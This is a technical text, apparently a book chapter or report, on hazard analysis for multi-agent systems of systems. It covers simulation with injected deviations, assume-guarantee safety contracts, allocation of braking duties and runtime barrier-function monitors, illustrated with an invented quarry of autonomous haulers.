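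An assessor can run a small test of repeatability without waiting for that research. Two analysts separately search for causes of the same unsafe combination, then compare lists. If one finds 20 causes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, they have found 25 between them. The second analyst found half of the first one's causes, which suggests that the second list contains about half of all the causes. That puts the total near 30, with about five still missing. The same calculation for the car study, with lists of 21 and 22 hazards and 13 in common, gives a total of about 36, so neither method found about six of the hazards. The estimate assumes that every cause is equally easy to find. Causes that are hard for everyone to find, such as a word that two controllers have always used differently, make the true total higher than the estimate.

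## Searching for hazards by simulation

Simulation can find some of the causes that two analysts both missed, whereas comparing their lists only gives an estimate of how many there are. The modeller writes rules for each member separately, and the computer works out what happens when all the members follow their rules at once, including in situations nobody thought to list. Repeating this thousands of times with different timings also gives an estimate of how often a hazard would arise, which STPA does not provide.

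Analysts often start with a "mental simulation", in which they write down what each agent knows and does, then reason through a sequence of events (Stroeve and Everdij, 2017, *Agent-based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport*). This method was enough for two haulers and one ramp. When there are too many interactions to follow, analysts turn the description into equations, give every parameter a value (with a range if uncertain), and run the model on a computer.

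### Injecting deviations into a military unit

In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) set out a five-step procedure and tried it on a simulated military unit fighting guerrillas. First, the analyst models each member as an agent with physical abilities and rules of behaviour. The unit has drones, driverless guns, and helicopters carrying infantry. The drones look for enemy positions and add them to a picture that every member shares. The guns fire on each position until the drones report that it is weak enough, and then the helicopters fly in to take it.

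Second, the analyst lists deviations, which are ways the members might depart from the plan. The analyst takes each channel through which members affect each other, such as a radio link or shared airspace, and applies seven guide words: omission, commission (something happens when it should not), early, late, too much, too little, and conflicting. In the invented quarry, an analyst who treated the ramp as a channel and applied "conflicting" to it would probably think of two opposing orders.

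Third, the analyst runs the model with many combinations of deviations. The military trial used 18 possible failures inside the members, such as a drone losing its communications. Each failure could be present or absent, giving 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) combinations. The York researchers ran them all and found three hazards by studying the results manually. They used only 8,000 runs for the next step, because nobody could run every combination for a larger system.

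Fourth, a machine-learning program looks for rules that link deviations to accidents. The team chose decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that lead to a prediction) because people can read them. Fifth, the analysts investigate each rule by watching some of the simulation runs it came from, deciding whether the same thing could happen in reality, and looking for a remedy.

### What the rules showed

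One simple rule was that drones 1 and 4 collided always and only when drone 4 had lost the sensors that detect other aircraft. A stranger one was that friendly artillery hit helicopter 1 when drone 4 had lost its communications, drone 2 had not, and gun 3 was either aiming accurately or scattering its fire widely. If the gun's aim was skewed to one side, it missed the helicopter.

Losing drone 4's communications was therefore enough to cause this accident with everything else working, but the accident did not happen when drone 2 also failed. The team watched the runs and saw that, without drone 4's reports, the unit discovered the enemy positions in a different order. That changed the order in which the guns fired and the helicopters flew out, and brought a helicopter to a position under fire. The timing is less of a coincidence than it looks, because guns and helicopters are all directed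 to the same few places soon after a drone finds them. Drone 4's route covered many of those places, so the team suggested sharing the search more evenly or adding a drone.

An analyst filling in a failure-mode table for drone 4 would probably have written that losing communications leaves gaps in the shared picture. The rule also shows that the team's own description of the hazard, "friendly forces in field of fire of inaccurate artillery", was too narrow, since accurate artillery was just as dangerous.

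For each accident, the program learned from the runs that contained it and the 192 runs in which nothing went wrong. Its accuracy is best compared with the last column below, which gives the score for always predicting the more common outcome.

| Accident | Runs containing it | Accuracy of the learned rules | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones 1 and 4 collide | 2,048 | 100% | 91.4% |
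| Friendly artillery hits helicopter 1 | 14 | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Enemy fire hits helicopter 1 | 6,657 | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The rules for enemy fire did slightly worse than a guess that ignored every deviation. All the scores come from the same runs the program learned from, so they don't show how well the rules would predict new runs. Only 192 of the 8,000 runs were safe, which suggests that the simulated unit was far more fragile than any an army would send out.

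In the trial, about 3% of the possible runs were enough to produce rules for all three hazards. But Alexander and colleagues already knew about those hazards, and they accept that they had not shown an engineer starting from the rules would discover them.

### Choosing which combinations to run

In a later version of the method, the analyst gives each deviation a probability and skips any combination that is too unlikely. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008), in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, borrow a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ per hour from the nuclear industry. If each failure has a probability of 10⁻³, as assumed in the 2006 trial, three failures together have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ and are simulated, while four have a probability of about 10⁻¹² and are skipped. Only 988 of the 262,144 combinations have three failures or fewer.

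This saving depends on the failures being independent, an assumption the York team called naive. If an analyst treated the four kinds of message on the invented quarry's radio network as independent, they would skip the case in which all four fail, even though a single network fault with a probability of 10⁻³ would cause it. The analyst should therefore enter each shared network, map or clock as a separate deviation.

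The later version also adds a tool that traces the log of a run backwards from the accident to the events that led to it. Its developers warn that a neat explanation can stop engineers from looking for another one.

### Giving each agent its own beliefs

The hazards a simulation can produce depend on what the modeller puts into it. Suppose a programmer models the quarry with a single variable, "ramp occupied". Site control and the operator both read this variable, and it changes the instant either gives an order. In that model, the two can never send haulers towards each other. To reproduce the conflict, the programmer must store each controller's belief about the ramp separately and let those beliefs become outdated.

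Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, started with a database of more than 4,000 air-traffic hazards, mostly from brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. After they removed duplicates and details of particular airports, 525 hazards remained. They took a random half of these and asked which model constructs could represent each hazard. A construct is a reusable piece of a model, such as one for how a controller ranks tasks or how ice forms on an aircraft.

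| Constructs available | Hazards modelled well | Modelled partly | Not modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 already in use at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 11 more from a university group in Amsterdam | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 14 new ones, making 38 | 92% | 6% | under 3% |

The most useful construct, multi-agent situation awareness, contributed to 41% of the hazards. It records what each agent, human or machine, believes about every other agent, and lets errors pass from one to the next. For example, two control centres may hold different versions of an aircraft's planned route. The construct for technical systems that switch between working and failed states came second, with 20%, and human error third, with 18%. A model limited to technical failures and human error would therefore leave out a large share of what these experts worried about.

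The team judged that the 38 constructs cover more than 97% of the hazards at least partly, but they did this by mental simulation and did not run the hazards on a computer. They also designed the last 14 constructs to fit hazards that the first 24 did not cover, and ten of the 38 apply to only one hazard each. Testing the constructs on the other half of the hazards, which Blom and colleagues set aside for that purpose, would give a fairer figure.

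Researchers also built a simulation around the Überlingen collision, in which a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave a crew opposite instructions. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* describes a general model of air traffic, including pilots, controllers, instruments, aircraft and airports. The analyst can set each thing that went wrong that night either to work or to fail again. The accident is then one scenario among many, and the analyst can explore which changes would have prevented it. The researchers found that people and automated systems acting without knowledge of each other's actions could produce unexpected behaviour that changed too fast to understand or control. The model is better suited to "what if" questions than to questions about frequency, since nobody knows how often most combinations of those settings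 occur.

### Tracing faults without a simulation

Combining the analyses that each member's maker has already done takes less work and still shows how hazards spread. *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, by Ali and Punnekkat, applies a technique called CompHAT to an underground mine where driverless ore carriers would share a tunnel with human-driven trucks. The analyst first examines each member with fault trees, event trees and failure-mode tables. A software tool, SoCPSTracer, then links the results in one graph and marks where a fault in one member affects another, where two faults have the same consequence, and where one member's safeguard could counter a fault in another.

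In the mine, one path starts with outdated software in the traffic management system. The software fails, the driverless machines lose contact with traffic management, and a collision becomes possible. The analyst can click on any fault to see what it leads to, or on the collision to see everything that contributes to it.

The graph contains only what the separate analyses put into it, so it would not show a conflict between two orders that are each correct. It also has no timings or probabilities, and its links between safeguards and hazards need checking. For example, the mine's graph lists an emergency stop as a countermeasure to collisions, but lost communication is one cause of collisions, and it would also prevent the safety controller from sending the stop command to the affected machine. Even so, the graph would be a good source of deviations to inject into a simulation.

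### Searching for rare failures

Trying combinations in order wastes most runs when accidents are rare. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation. It receives a reward for steering the simulation towards a failure, and the reward is larger if the events along the way are likely. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), researchers have used the method on aircraft, road vehicles and ships.

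Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship's collision-avoidance system with a program trained to steer several other ships at once and try to cause a collision. Since real crews do not try to hit each other, the reward discourages abrupt changes of course. The trained program worked across different encounters and remained effective when the team replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

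Their set-up suits groups with several owners, because each maker can supply a sealed model that runs without revealing its software. A hauler firm that refused to share its code with a quarry company might agree to supply one. But the tester sees only part of what happens inside each model, so the learning program has to compensate by remembering earlier observations.

Searches of this kind can find many more failures than simpler ones. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) divides the search among several cooperating programs. On a simulated highway, they found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 12 for a single program. The advantage was less clear at a roundabout, where several programs that did not cooperate were sometimes the better choice. The programs were all testing a single automated driving system, so the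 result is only indirect evidence about groups of vehicles.

The programs chose scenarios for their danger, so 52 and 12 per 100 are not accident rates. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The third requires either runs that reflect how often each situation occurs in practice or a correction for situations the tester made more common.

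### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a team runs a simulation n times and sees no accident. If the true chance of an accident in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the team can claim only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million clean runs.

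If each run simulates one trip up or down the quarry's ramp and takes a second to compute, three million runs take 35 days on one processor, or a little over eight hours on a hundred. Real haulers making 12 trips an hour would need more than 28 years to make as many trips. One accident in the three million runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need 4.7 million runs to make the same claim. Fixing the fault that caused the accident changes the system, so the team must then start counting again.

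Rare-event techniques, such as those Blom and colleagues use for air traffic, need fewer runs. One approach divides the path to an accident into stages. Suppose the two controllers give conflicting orders on one trip in 100, the haulers fail to detect each other in time in one conflict in 100, and the emergency stop then fails one time in 100. An accident would then occur on one trip in a million. The team can estimate the probability of each stage from 10,000 runs that start where the previous stage ended, for a total of 30,000 runs instead of three million. The result would typically be within about 17% of the model's true rate if the starting points for each stage are representative.

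All these figures apply only to the model. A team that used the single "ramp occupied" variable could complete three million runs without a conflict and calculate a bound of one in a million. But in the quarry, at the dispatch rate assumed earlier, about one pair of trips in five would overlap. More runs would lower the bound without correcting the error in the model.

Repeating normal operation is also a poor way to find rare failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which concerns groups of software agents built on language models, recommends adversarial tests and deliberate interventions instead. It would make sense to search for failures first, correct any that are found, and only then start counting runs without failures.

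### Checking the model against field data

Collisions are too rare to check a model against, so the quarry company could use the more frequent events that lead up to them. It could log trip times, stopping distances, delays in position reports, and the intervals between the two controllers' orders. It should compare these with the model's values, using records that the modellers did not use to build the model. It could also feed a day's recorded orders into the model and see whether the simulated haulers end up where the real ones did.

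Near misses test more of the model at once. Suppose the model predicts hard braking on one trip in 200. Over 10,000 trips, or about five weeks of continuous work, it would predict 50 cases, and the actual count would usually vary by about 7 either way by chance. If the log shows 90, the model is wrong. The team then needs to find the missing cause, which might also affect collisions, rather than just multiply the model's braking rate by 1.8 to make the totals agree. If the log shows 52, the company has good reason to trust the model on braking, but weaker reason to trust it on what happens when braking fails.

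*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures found in simulators often do not occur in the real system. Its method uses a small number of real tests to learn where the simulator is misleading, then uses the results to choose the next real tests. In driving, object handling and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many real failures as random testing and other adaptive methods. The tests were on single machines, but the approach could work for groups, for example by using a few supervised trips on the ramp to correct thousands of simulated ones.

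Some differences between the model and reality will remain. In NLR's method, analysts list these differences, including uncertain parameters, omitted hazards, and places where the modellers may have misunderstood the planned operation, and estimate how much each could change the calculated risk. Analysts cannot list a hazard that nobody has thought of, so operators still need to compare actual incidents with the model's predictions once the system is running. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly give this evidence more weight than any produced before the system runs. They also warn that engineers who see a detailed model with an attractive animation can come to believe that hazards are absent when the model has only failed to show them.

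## Dividing a shared constraint among the agents

The remedy for a hazard starts as a constraint on the whole group, such as the ban on opposing travel on the invented quarry's ramp. Neither hauler can ensure that the ban is met, because neither controls the other. Engineers have to turn the constraint into duties that each agent can carry out with its own brakes, sensors and commands. If every agent carries out its duties, the group constraint must hold.

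### Listing responsibilities before assigning them

*Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) uses STPA to derive the control responsibilities that safe flight requires for an advanced rotorcraft concept. It then compares ways of dividing those responsibilities between the pilot and the automation, looking at the benefits and tradeoffs of each for safety and for human factors (how well the work suits human abilities). The designer uses the comparison to choose an architecture. Deriving the responsibilities first helps avoid leaving out a duty that suits none of the agents, which can easily happen when a designer starts by asking what each available agent should do.

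The same order works for the ramp in the invented quarry. The table compares two allocations.

| Responsibility | Site control has sole command | Operator keeps an emergency command |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether a hauler is on the ramp | Site control | Site control, which must also show the operator |
| Decide which hauler goes next | Site control | Site control, except when rock is coming loose |
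| Hold the other hauler back | Site control | Site control, including when the operator sends a hauler |
| Move a hauler away from loose rock | Nobody who can see the rock | Operator |

Someone who began with site control's existing functions might never have written the fourth row.

The quarry company needs a written division of duties that each hauler's owner can build to and test without seeing another owner's software. Because it works with haulers that belong to other firms, it cannot keep moving duties between them until the result is satisfactory, as a rotorcraft designer can with a pilot and automation.

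### The terms of a safety contract

A safety contract states what an agent guarantees, provided that stated assumptions about the others and the environment hold. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give the standard definition in terms of sets of behaviours. For the quarry, one behaviour would be a complete record of every position, speed and message over time. The assumptions *A* (not to be confused with hauler A) are all the behaviours in which the agent's surroundings do what it needs. The guarantees *G* are all the behaviours in which the agent does its duty. If *M* is the set of behaviours the agent can actually produce, it satisfies the contract when

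*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

The contract requires the agent to meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, and does not constrain the agent otherwise.

Suppose hauler A has contract 1, hauler B has contract 2, and *S* is the set of behaviours that satisfy the shared constraint. Engineers then need to check two things:

- Each agent's guarantees meet the other's assumptions: *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂.
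- The guarantees together meet the shared constraint: *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *S*.

*Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) requires the first condition between neighbouring agents. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use the second as one of their tests for a set of duties in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Assumptions about the road or the weather need a guarantee from somebody else, such as the company that maintains the road.

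Contracts suit a group with several owners because each firm can design its machine separately, knowing that the combination will meet the site's requirement. They also help replace a member that leaves. Incer and colleagues describe an operation called the quotient, which uses the requirement for the whole and the contract of the existing part to calculate what the missing part must guarantee. If hauler B's owner withdrew, the quarry company could use the quotient to write the specification for a replacement.

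### A 40-metre contract that needed 56 metres

Suppose the quarry also has a level, straight, single-lane road on which haulers drive at 8 metres per second. As a last defence against a head-on collision, the company wants a contract under which two haulers that meet there will both stop in time. The contract assumes that every hauler brakes at 2 metres per second squared or better. It requires each hauler to start braking as hard as it can within 0.5 seconds of the gap between them falling to a set distance.

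Each hauler covers 8 × 0.5 = 4 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop, which makes 20 metres in all. Two haulers need 40 metres between them, so the company writes 40 metres into the contract.

The braking figure came from tests of empty haulers. A loaded one brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 8² / (2 × 1) = 32 metres to stop, or 36 metres including the reaction. A loaded hauler and an empty one therefore need 56 metres between them, 16 more than the contract allows. They would collide about 3.2 seconds after the gap fell to 40 metres, still closing at 8 metres per second, half their closing speed before braking.

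Neither hauler broke the contract, since both reacted in time and braked as hard as they could. The braking rate of 2 metres per second squared was an assumption, and once it was false, nobody had any obligations under the contract. If the company had made that rate a guarantee, the loaded hauler's owner would have been in breach, and would have had a good reason to test a loaded hauler before signing. Listing a number as an assumption or a guarantee therefore determines who has to check it. For each assumption, an assessor should find the guarantee or inspection that makes it true.

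### When each agent relies on the other

Contracts can also fail even when every number in them is right. Suppose the company closes the ramp for resurfacing and asks both hauler firms to keep off it. Neither firm wants to lose loads while its competitor keeps working, so each offers the same contract, which promises that its own hauler will stay off the ramp provided that the other hauler does.

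These contracts pass both checks, because each guarantee is exactly what the other contract assumes, and together the guarantees keep the ramp empty. But if both haulers drive onto the ramp at the same moment, both assumptions are false, so neither hauler has broken its contract. The argument that the ramp will stay empty is circular, because it relies on A staying off to show that B does, and on B staying off to show that A does.

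*A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that such circular reasoning prevents an engineer from deducing the safety of the whole directly from the contracts, even though the conclusion looks obvious. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give a mathematical counterexample. Leaving out its sudden jumps, it concerns a device whose output *x* starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of its input. The device satisfies a simple contract, which is that if the input stays at zero, so does the output. If an engineer connects the output back to the input, the equation becomes

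d*x*/d*t* = ∛*x*, with *x* = 0 at the start

One solution stays at zero forever. Another is *x* = (2*t*/3)^(3/2), which leaves zero immediately without any external input and reaches about 0.54 after one unit of time. In this second solution, the assumption and the guarantee fail at the same time, so the contract is never broken.

This example depends on the cube root being infinitely steep at zero, and few machines react so sharply to a tiny input. But software does, because a command can change from "wait" to "go" in a single step. So the risk is greatest in contracts about permissions and orders, and smaller in contracts about temperatures or speeds that change smoothly.

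### Breaking the circle

The simplest solution is to put the agents in order, so that each relies only on those before it. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that ordinary contracts are enough in such a chain. Hauler A's firm could agree to keep A off the closed ramp whatever B does, and B's firm could then make its own agreement depend on A. Incer and colleagues' software tool will not combine two contracts if each component's output feeds the other's input and both sets of assumptions depend on those inputs. The braking contract needs no ordering, since each hauler can stop within its own distance regardless of what the other does.

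If two agents must rely on each other, their contracts can still be sound when each guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption behind it, a condition Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud call strong satisfaction. In the quarry, suppose each hauler waits 10 metres from the ramp, needs 2 seconds to reach it, and may not move until it learns that the other has entered. Each can then guarantee that if the other has stayed off the ramp until now, it will itself stay off for at least 2 more seconds. Neither hauler is on the ramp at the start, and neither can enter until at least 2 seconds after the other has, so neither can enter first and they cannot enter together.

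The extra time must not shrink toward zero, because extensions of 1 second, then a half, then a quarter, and so on would never add up to more than 2 seconds. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore requires the same extra time at every moment. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud let it vary, but their proof then works only if the guarantee includes its own limit (for example, "at most 8 metres per second" rather than "less than 8").

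Slack between the contracts has a similar effect. Suppose each hauler's contract guarantees a speed of at most 7 metres per second, provided that the other stays at or below 8. If neither hauler's speed can jump by as much as 1 metre per second in an instant, neither can go straight from keeping its guarantee to violating the other's assumption. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud show that ordinary contracts are sound in a loop when the slack is larger than any sudden jump in the output. The slack reduces performance, because each hauler drives more slowly than the other could tolerate.

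Adalat and colleagues instead certify all the duties at once. Their opening example has the same form as the quarry's ramp. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If 0 means "wait" and 1 means "enter", an agent that allows for anything the other might do can never enter. Both haulers would wait forever, which is safe, but no rock would be moved. If B has a duty to wait, A can enter.

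To certify such a set of duties, a program first lists every joint state of the agents and their surroundings. It deletes each state in which an agent has already broken its duty. It then deletes each state for which it cannot find a set of permitted actions for every agent, with at least one action in each set, such that every combination leads only to states still on the list. Each deletion may make other states unacceptable, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the duties are sound together, even though each relies on the others. Each agent then receives a list of its permitted actions for each remaining state. It can act without consulting the others, as long as it can tell from its own observations which list applies.

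In one of Adalat and colleagues' test environments, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. It is safe to let the runner through because the holders have a duty to stay on their plates until it reaches the goal. In three of the six environments, the researchers found that no set of permissions could meet the safety requirement if each agent had to allow for anything the others might do, so some tasks require agents to rely on each other.

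The agents in these tests share one goal, whereas the quarry's haulers have rival owners. The check also requires a model of the whole group, and each added member multiplies the model's size. If each hauler had 1,000 states, two would have a million joint states and three would have a billion. The proof covers switching between sets of duties only if the switch happens between runs of the task. In the quarry, this would mean changing from "B waits" to "A waits" only when the ramp is empty.

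### Equal shares, capability, priority or a single party

Sound contracts don't determine how much each agent should do. On the level road, the company has 56 metres to divide between a loaded hauler and an empty one, and it could do so in at least four ways.

| Rule | Duties on the level road | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each hauler stops within 28 metres | Nobody needs to know how well another firm's hauler brakes | The loaded hauler must slow to 7 metres per second, and the empty one has 8 metres to spare |
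| By capability | The loaded hauler stops within 36 metres, the empty one within 20 | Both can drive at 8 metres per second | Safety depends on correct braking figures from every owner |
| Priority | The empty hauler waits off the road until the loaded one has left | The haulers do not meet | Every hauler must know which of them has priority |
| One party | Site control admits one hauler at a time | It is clear who is responsible | One mistake by site control defeats the rule |

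With equal shares, the owner whose hauler is loaded bears the slower trip, even though the split looks fair. Dividing by capability keeps traffic moving but gives owners little reason to improve their brakes. If B's owner paid for brakes that slowed it at 4 metres per second squared, B would need only 12 metres and the gap could shrink to 48, so both firms would benefit though only one had paid. With equal shares, B's owner would keep the benefit, because B could drive faster within the same 28 metres.

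The fairness of a priority rule depends on what earns priority. Favouring loaded haulers treats the two firms alike over a day, since every hauler goes up full and comes back empty. If one firm's haulers always had priority, the other firm would lose loads to keep both firms safe.

A single party can hold the whole duty only if it can carry it out. Neither hauler can, because neither can stop the other, but site control can keep one of them off the road.

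The rule also determines what evidence exists after a collision, but not who is legally liable. With fixed distances, investigators can check each hauler's log to see whether it stopped within its share. With a priority rule, they need accurate clocks and a trustworthy record of which hauler had priority. If site control had the whole duty, blame would fall mainly on the quarry company, and the hauler firms would have less reason to take care.

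At the loading point in Volvo's real electric quarry, a single server applies a priority rule, according to the University of York's *SUCCESS* (2020), the final report of a project led by Mälardalen University. Only one hauler may be at the loading point at a time. When a second hauler touches a sensor at the entrance to the zone, the server orders it to queue. Once the first hauler is loaded, the server sends it out and lets the next one in at no more than 20 kilometres per hour. The project team did not want to rely on the haulers' collision-avoidance systems alone, because a hauler that enters a congested zone too fast may not have enough distance to stop.

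The hypothetical quarry could use two layers in the same way. Site control would admit one hauler at a time, loaded ones first, and the 56-metre braking contract would apply if site control failed. The braking distances should depend on each hauler's braking capability, because a rarely needed backup should not slow every trip.

### Measuring how much each agent can tolerate

Capability is harder to measure when agents constantly affect each other, as generators and consumers do on a power network. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, start from the largest disturbance that an agent can withstand while still doing its job. For two agents, a program calculates this limit for the first and requires the second to keep its disturbance of the first within it. The second may then tolerate less disturbance itself, which tightens the requirement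 on the first. The program repeats this for each agent in turn until neither requirement changes. For limits of this simple form, equal in both directions, the result is the loosest pair of contracts that works.

With more than two agents, the program divides each agent's tolerance among its neighbours using weights that add up to 1. An engineer can give a larger allowance to a neighbour that is hard to keep steady, which leaves less for the others. The contracts are still sound but may be stricter than necessary.

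Monir and colleagues tried this on a simulated microgrid, a small power network, with two sources and three loads. The voltages had to be within 45 volts of the 450-volt target at the fifteenth time step. The calculated tolerances ranged from ±24.73 for unit 5 to ±75.66 for unit 4. Both units were loads with the same demand and capacitance, but unit 4 had three neighbours and unit 5 had only one, which probably explains the threefold difference. Two identical haulers could likewise need different contracts if one worked on a more exposed part of the site.

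### How far one faulty member can push the rest

All these divisions assume that every agent does its share. An assessor also needs to know how much the others would have to do if one agent failed or an attacker took control of it. Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical, so engineers calculate an index for each agent and combine the indices.

*A Compositional Approach to Safety-Critical Resilient Control for Systems with Coupled Dynamics* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a score *h* that is positive when the shared constraint is met with room to spare and zero at the constraint's limit. (Such scores also underlie barrier functions, which are used to keep agents within limits as they act.) For each vulnerable member, the paper calculates the fastest rate at which the member's own behaviour could lower the score, whatever commands it receives. A separate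 index covers the effect on the score through the member's connections to others.

The example is three connected rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20 °C. An attacker controls the heating in room 1. In the worst case, the room's own behaviour lowers the score at a rate of 22.05 and its connections lower it by a further 2.636, about 24.7 in total. At the limit, the other two rooms must together raise the score at least that fast. Weights that add up to 1 divide this requirement between them. Equal weights require about 12.3 from each room, while a weight of 1 puts the whole requirement on one room. In the simulation, the average temperature stayed within its limits.

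The healthy rooms had an easier task than real neighbours might, because their controls ranged from −2 to 2 while the attacker's ranged only from 0 to 0.6. Still, the method has an advantage for groups with several owners, because the healthy members need to know only the faulty member's indices, not its full design. For example, a hauler firm could supply two numbers and keep its software secret.

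Safety can also depend on how long a fault lasts. Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2023), in *A Compositional Resilience Index for Computationally Efficient Safety Analysis of Interconnected Systems*, use an index that includes a safety margin, the longest fault a member can tolerate, and the time it then needs to recover. They calculate it for two chemical reactors that must stay between 300 and 400 kelvin, before and after connecting the first reactor's outflow to the second.

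| Second reactor | Alone | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Margin to keep inside the temperature limits | About 5.3 kelvin | About 8.8 kelvin |
| Longest tolerable fault | About 105 seconds | About 85 seconds |
| Time to recover before another fault | About 80 seconds | About 8 minutes |

After the connection, the longest fault the second reactor could tolerate was about a fifth shorter and its recovery time was about six times longer, although nobody had altered the reactor itself. An owner who had tested it alone and promised to repair any fault within 100 seconds would have kept it safe before the connection but not after. Combining the indices takes little computation, since in common cases it requires only a set of linear inequalities for each member, so the assessor can repeat the calculation whenever a member joins. The published result comes from a simulation of two reactors, so we can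 infer little from it about how conservative the index would be for a group of 50.

For the haulers on the level road, a rough index is how late the brakes can engage without causing a collision. A hauler that fails to brake uses up 8 metres of the gap every second, so a gap of exactly 56 metres allows no delay and a gap of 72 metres allows 2 seconds. If hauler B never brakes, no gap is long enough, because A can stop but cannot get out of the way. No requirement on A's brakes can make up for that, so the company would need a way to stop B that does not depend on B's own driving software.

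## Enforcing constraints while the agents act

A runtime monitor could stop hauler B without relying on B's driving software. It is a simple, trusted component that checks a machine's behaviour in operation and overrides it before it breaks a constraint. Monitors are most useful when the main controller is too complicated to verify, as a neural network usually is. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor, and the hauler's owner can retrain the network without repeating all the safety work.

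*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways for a monitor to intervene. It can filter the commands by making small corrections. It can switch to a planned safety manoeuvre and then return control. Or it can latch, keeping control until the situation meets set criteria, like an emergency brake that stays on until a technician releases it. Filtering disrupts the work least but needs the most mathematics.

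### A margin that may shrink only so fast

Filters often use a control barrier function, a safety score *h* like the one for the three connected rooms, which falls to zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls to zero as *h* does, so *h* never drops below zero.

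The definition in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) also requires every safe state to offer at least one command that satisfies the rule. The gap between two haulers therefore cannot serve as *h*. It shrinks at their closing speed, which brakes cannot change instantly, so two fast haulers could reach a state in which no command satisfies the rule.

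The gap minus both braking distances is a better choice for *h* on the level road in the invented quarry. Suppose the haulers are 40 metres apart, each driving at 8 metres per second and able to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring delay, each needs 16 metres to stop, so *h* = 40 − 16 − 16 = 8 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by at most 4 metres per second.

If neither hauler brakes, *h* falls at the closing speed of 16 metres per second. Braking slows this fall, because a slower hauler needs less room to stop. At this speed, each metre per second squared of deceleration saves 4 metres per second. If the haulers decelerate at *a*₁ and *a*₂, the rule becomes

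−16 + 4(*a*₁ + *a*₂) ≥ −4

so the decelerations must add up to at least 3 metres per second squared. An equal split gives each hauler 1.5. Neither can satisfy the rule alone, because neither can brake harder than 2. If A brakes fully and B does nothing, *h* falls by 8 metres per second and reaches zero after one second. From then on, the haulers will collide even if B brakes as hard as it can.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. When the haulers are each travelling at 8 metres per second, α = 0.5 first requires braking at a gap of 64 metres. With α = 2, braking starts at 40 metres and must be harder. A low value gives a smoother ride but slows haulers that still have plenty of room.

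### Splitting the braking between unequal machines

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, applied barrier functions to robots with different acceleration limits. Their filter replaces the commands from the robots' own controllers with the closest set that satisfies the barrier constraint for every pair of robots. Since this requires a central computer, they also divided each pair's constraint between the two robots in proportion to their acceleration limits, so that each robot could filter its own commands.

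In the hardware test, three small Khepera robots, with acceleration limited to 2.0 metres per second squared, exchanged places with a larger Magellan Pro limited to 0.5. A Khepera meeting the Magellan was therefore assigned 80% of the collision-avoidance constraint. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four arrived without a collision. A simulation with six robots also succeeded.

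The robots do not need to know each other's acceleration limits in advance. Each can start with a low estimate of another's limit and raise it after seeing the other accelerate harder than estimated. Wang and colleagues proved that this is safe as long as no estimate exceeds the true limit. The quarry's 40-metre braking contract violated this condition because it used an empty hauler's braking limit for a loaded one.

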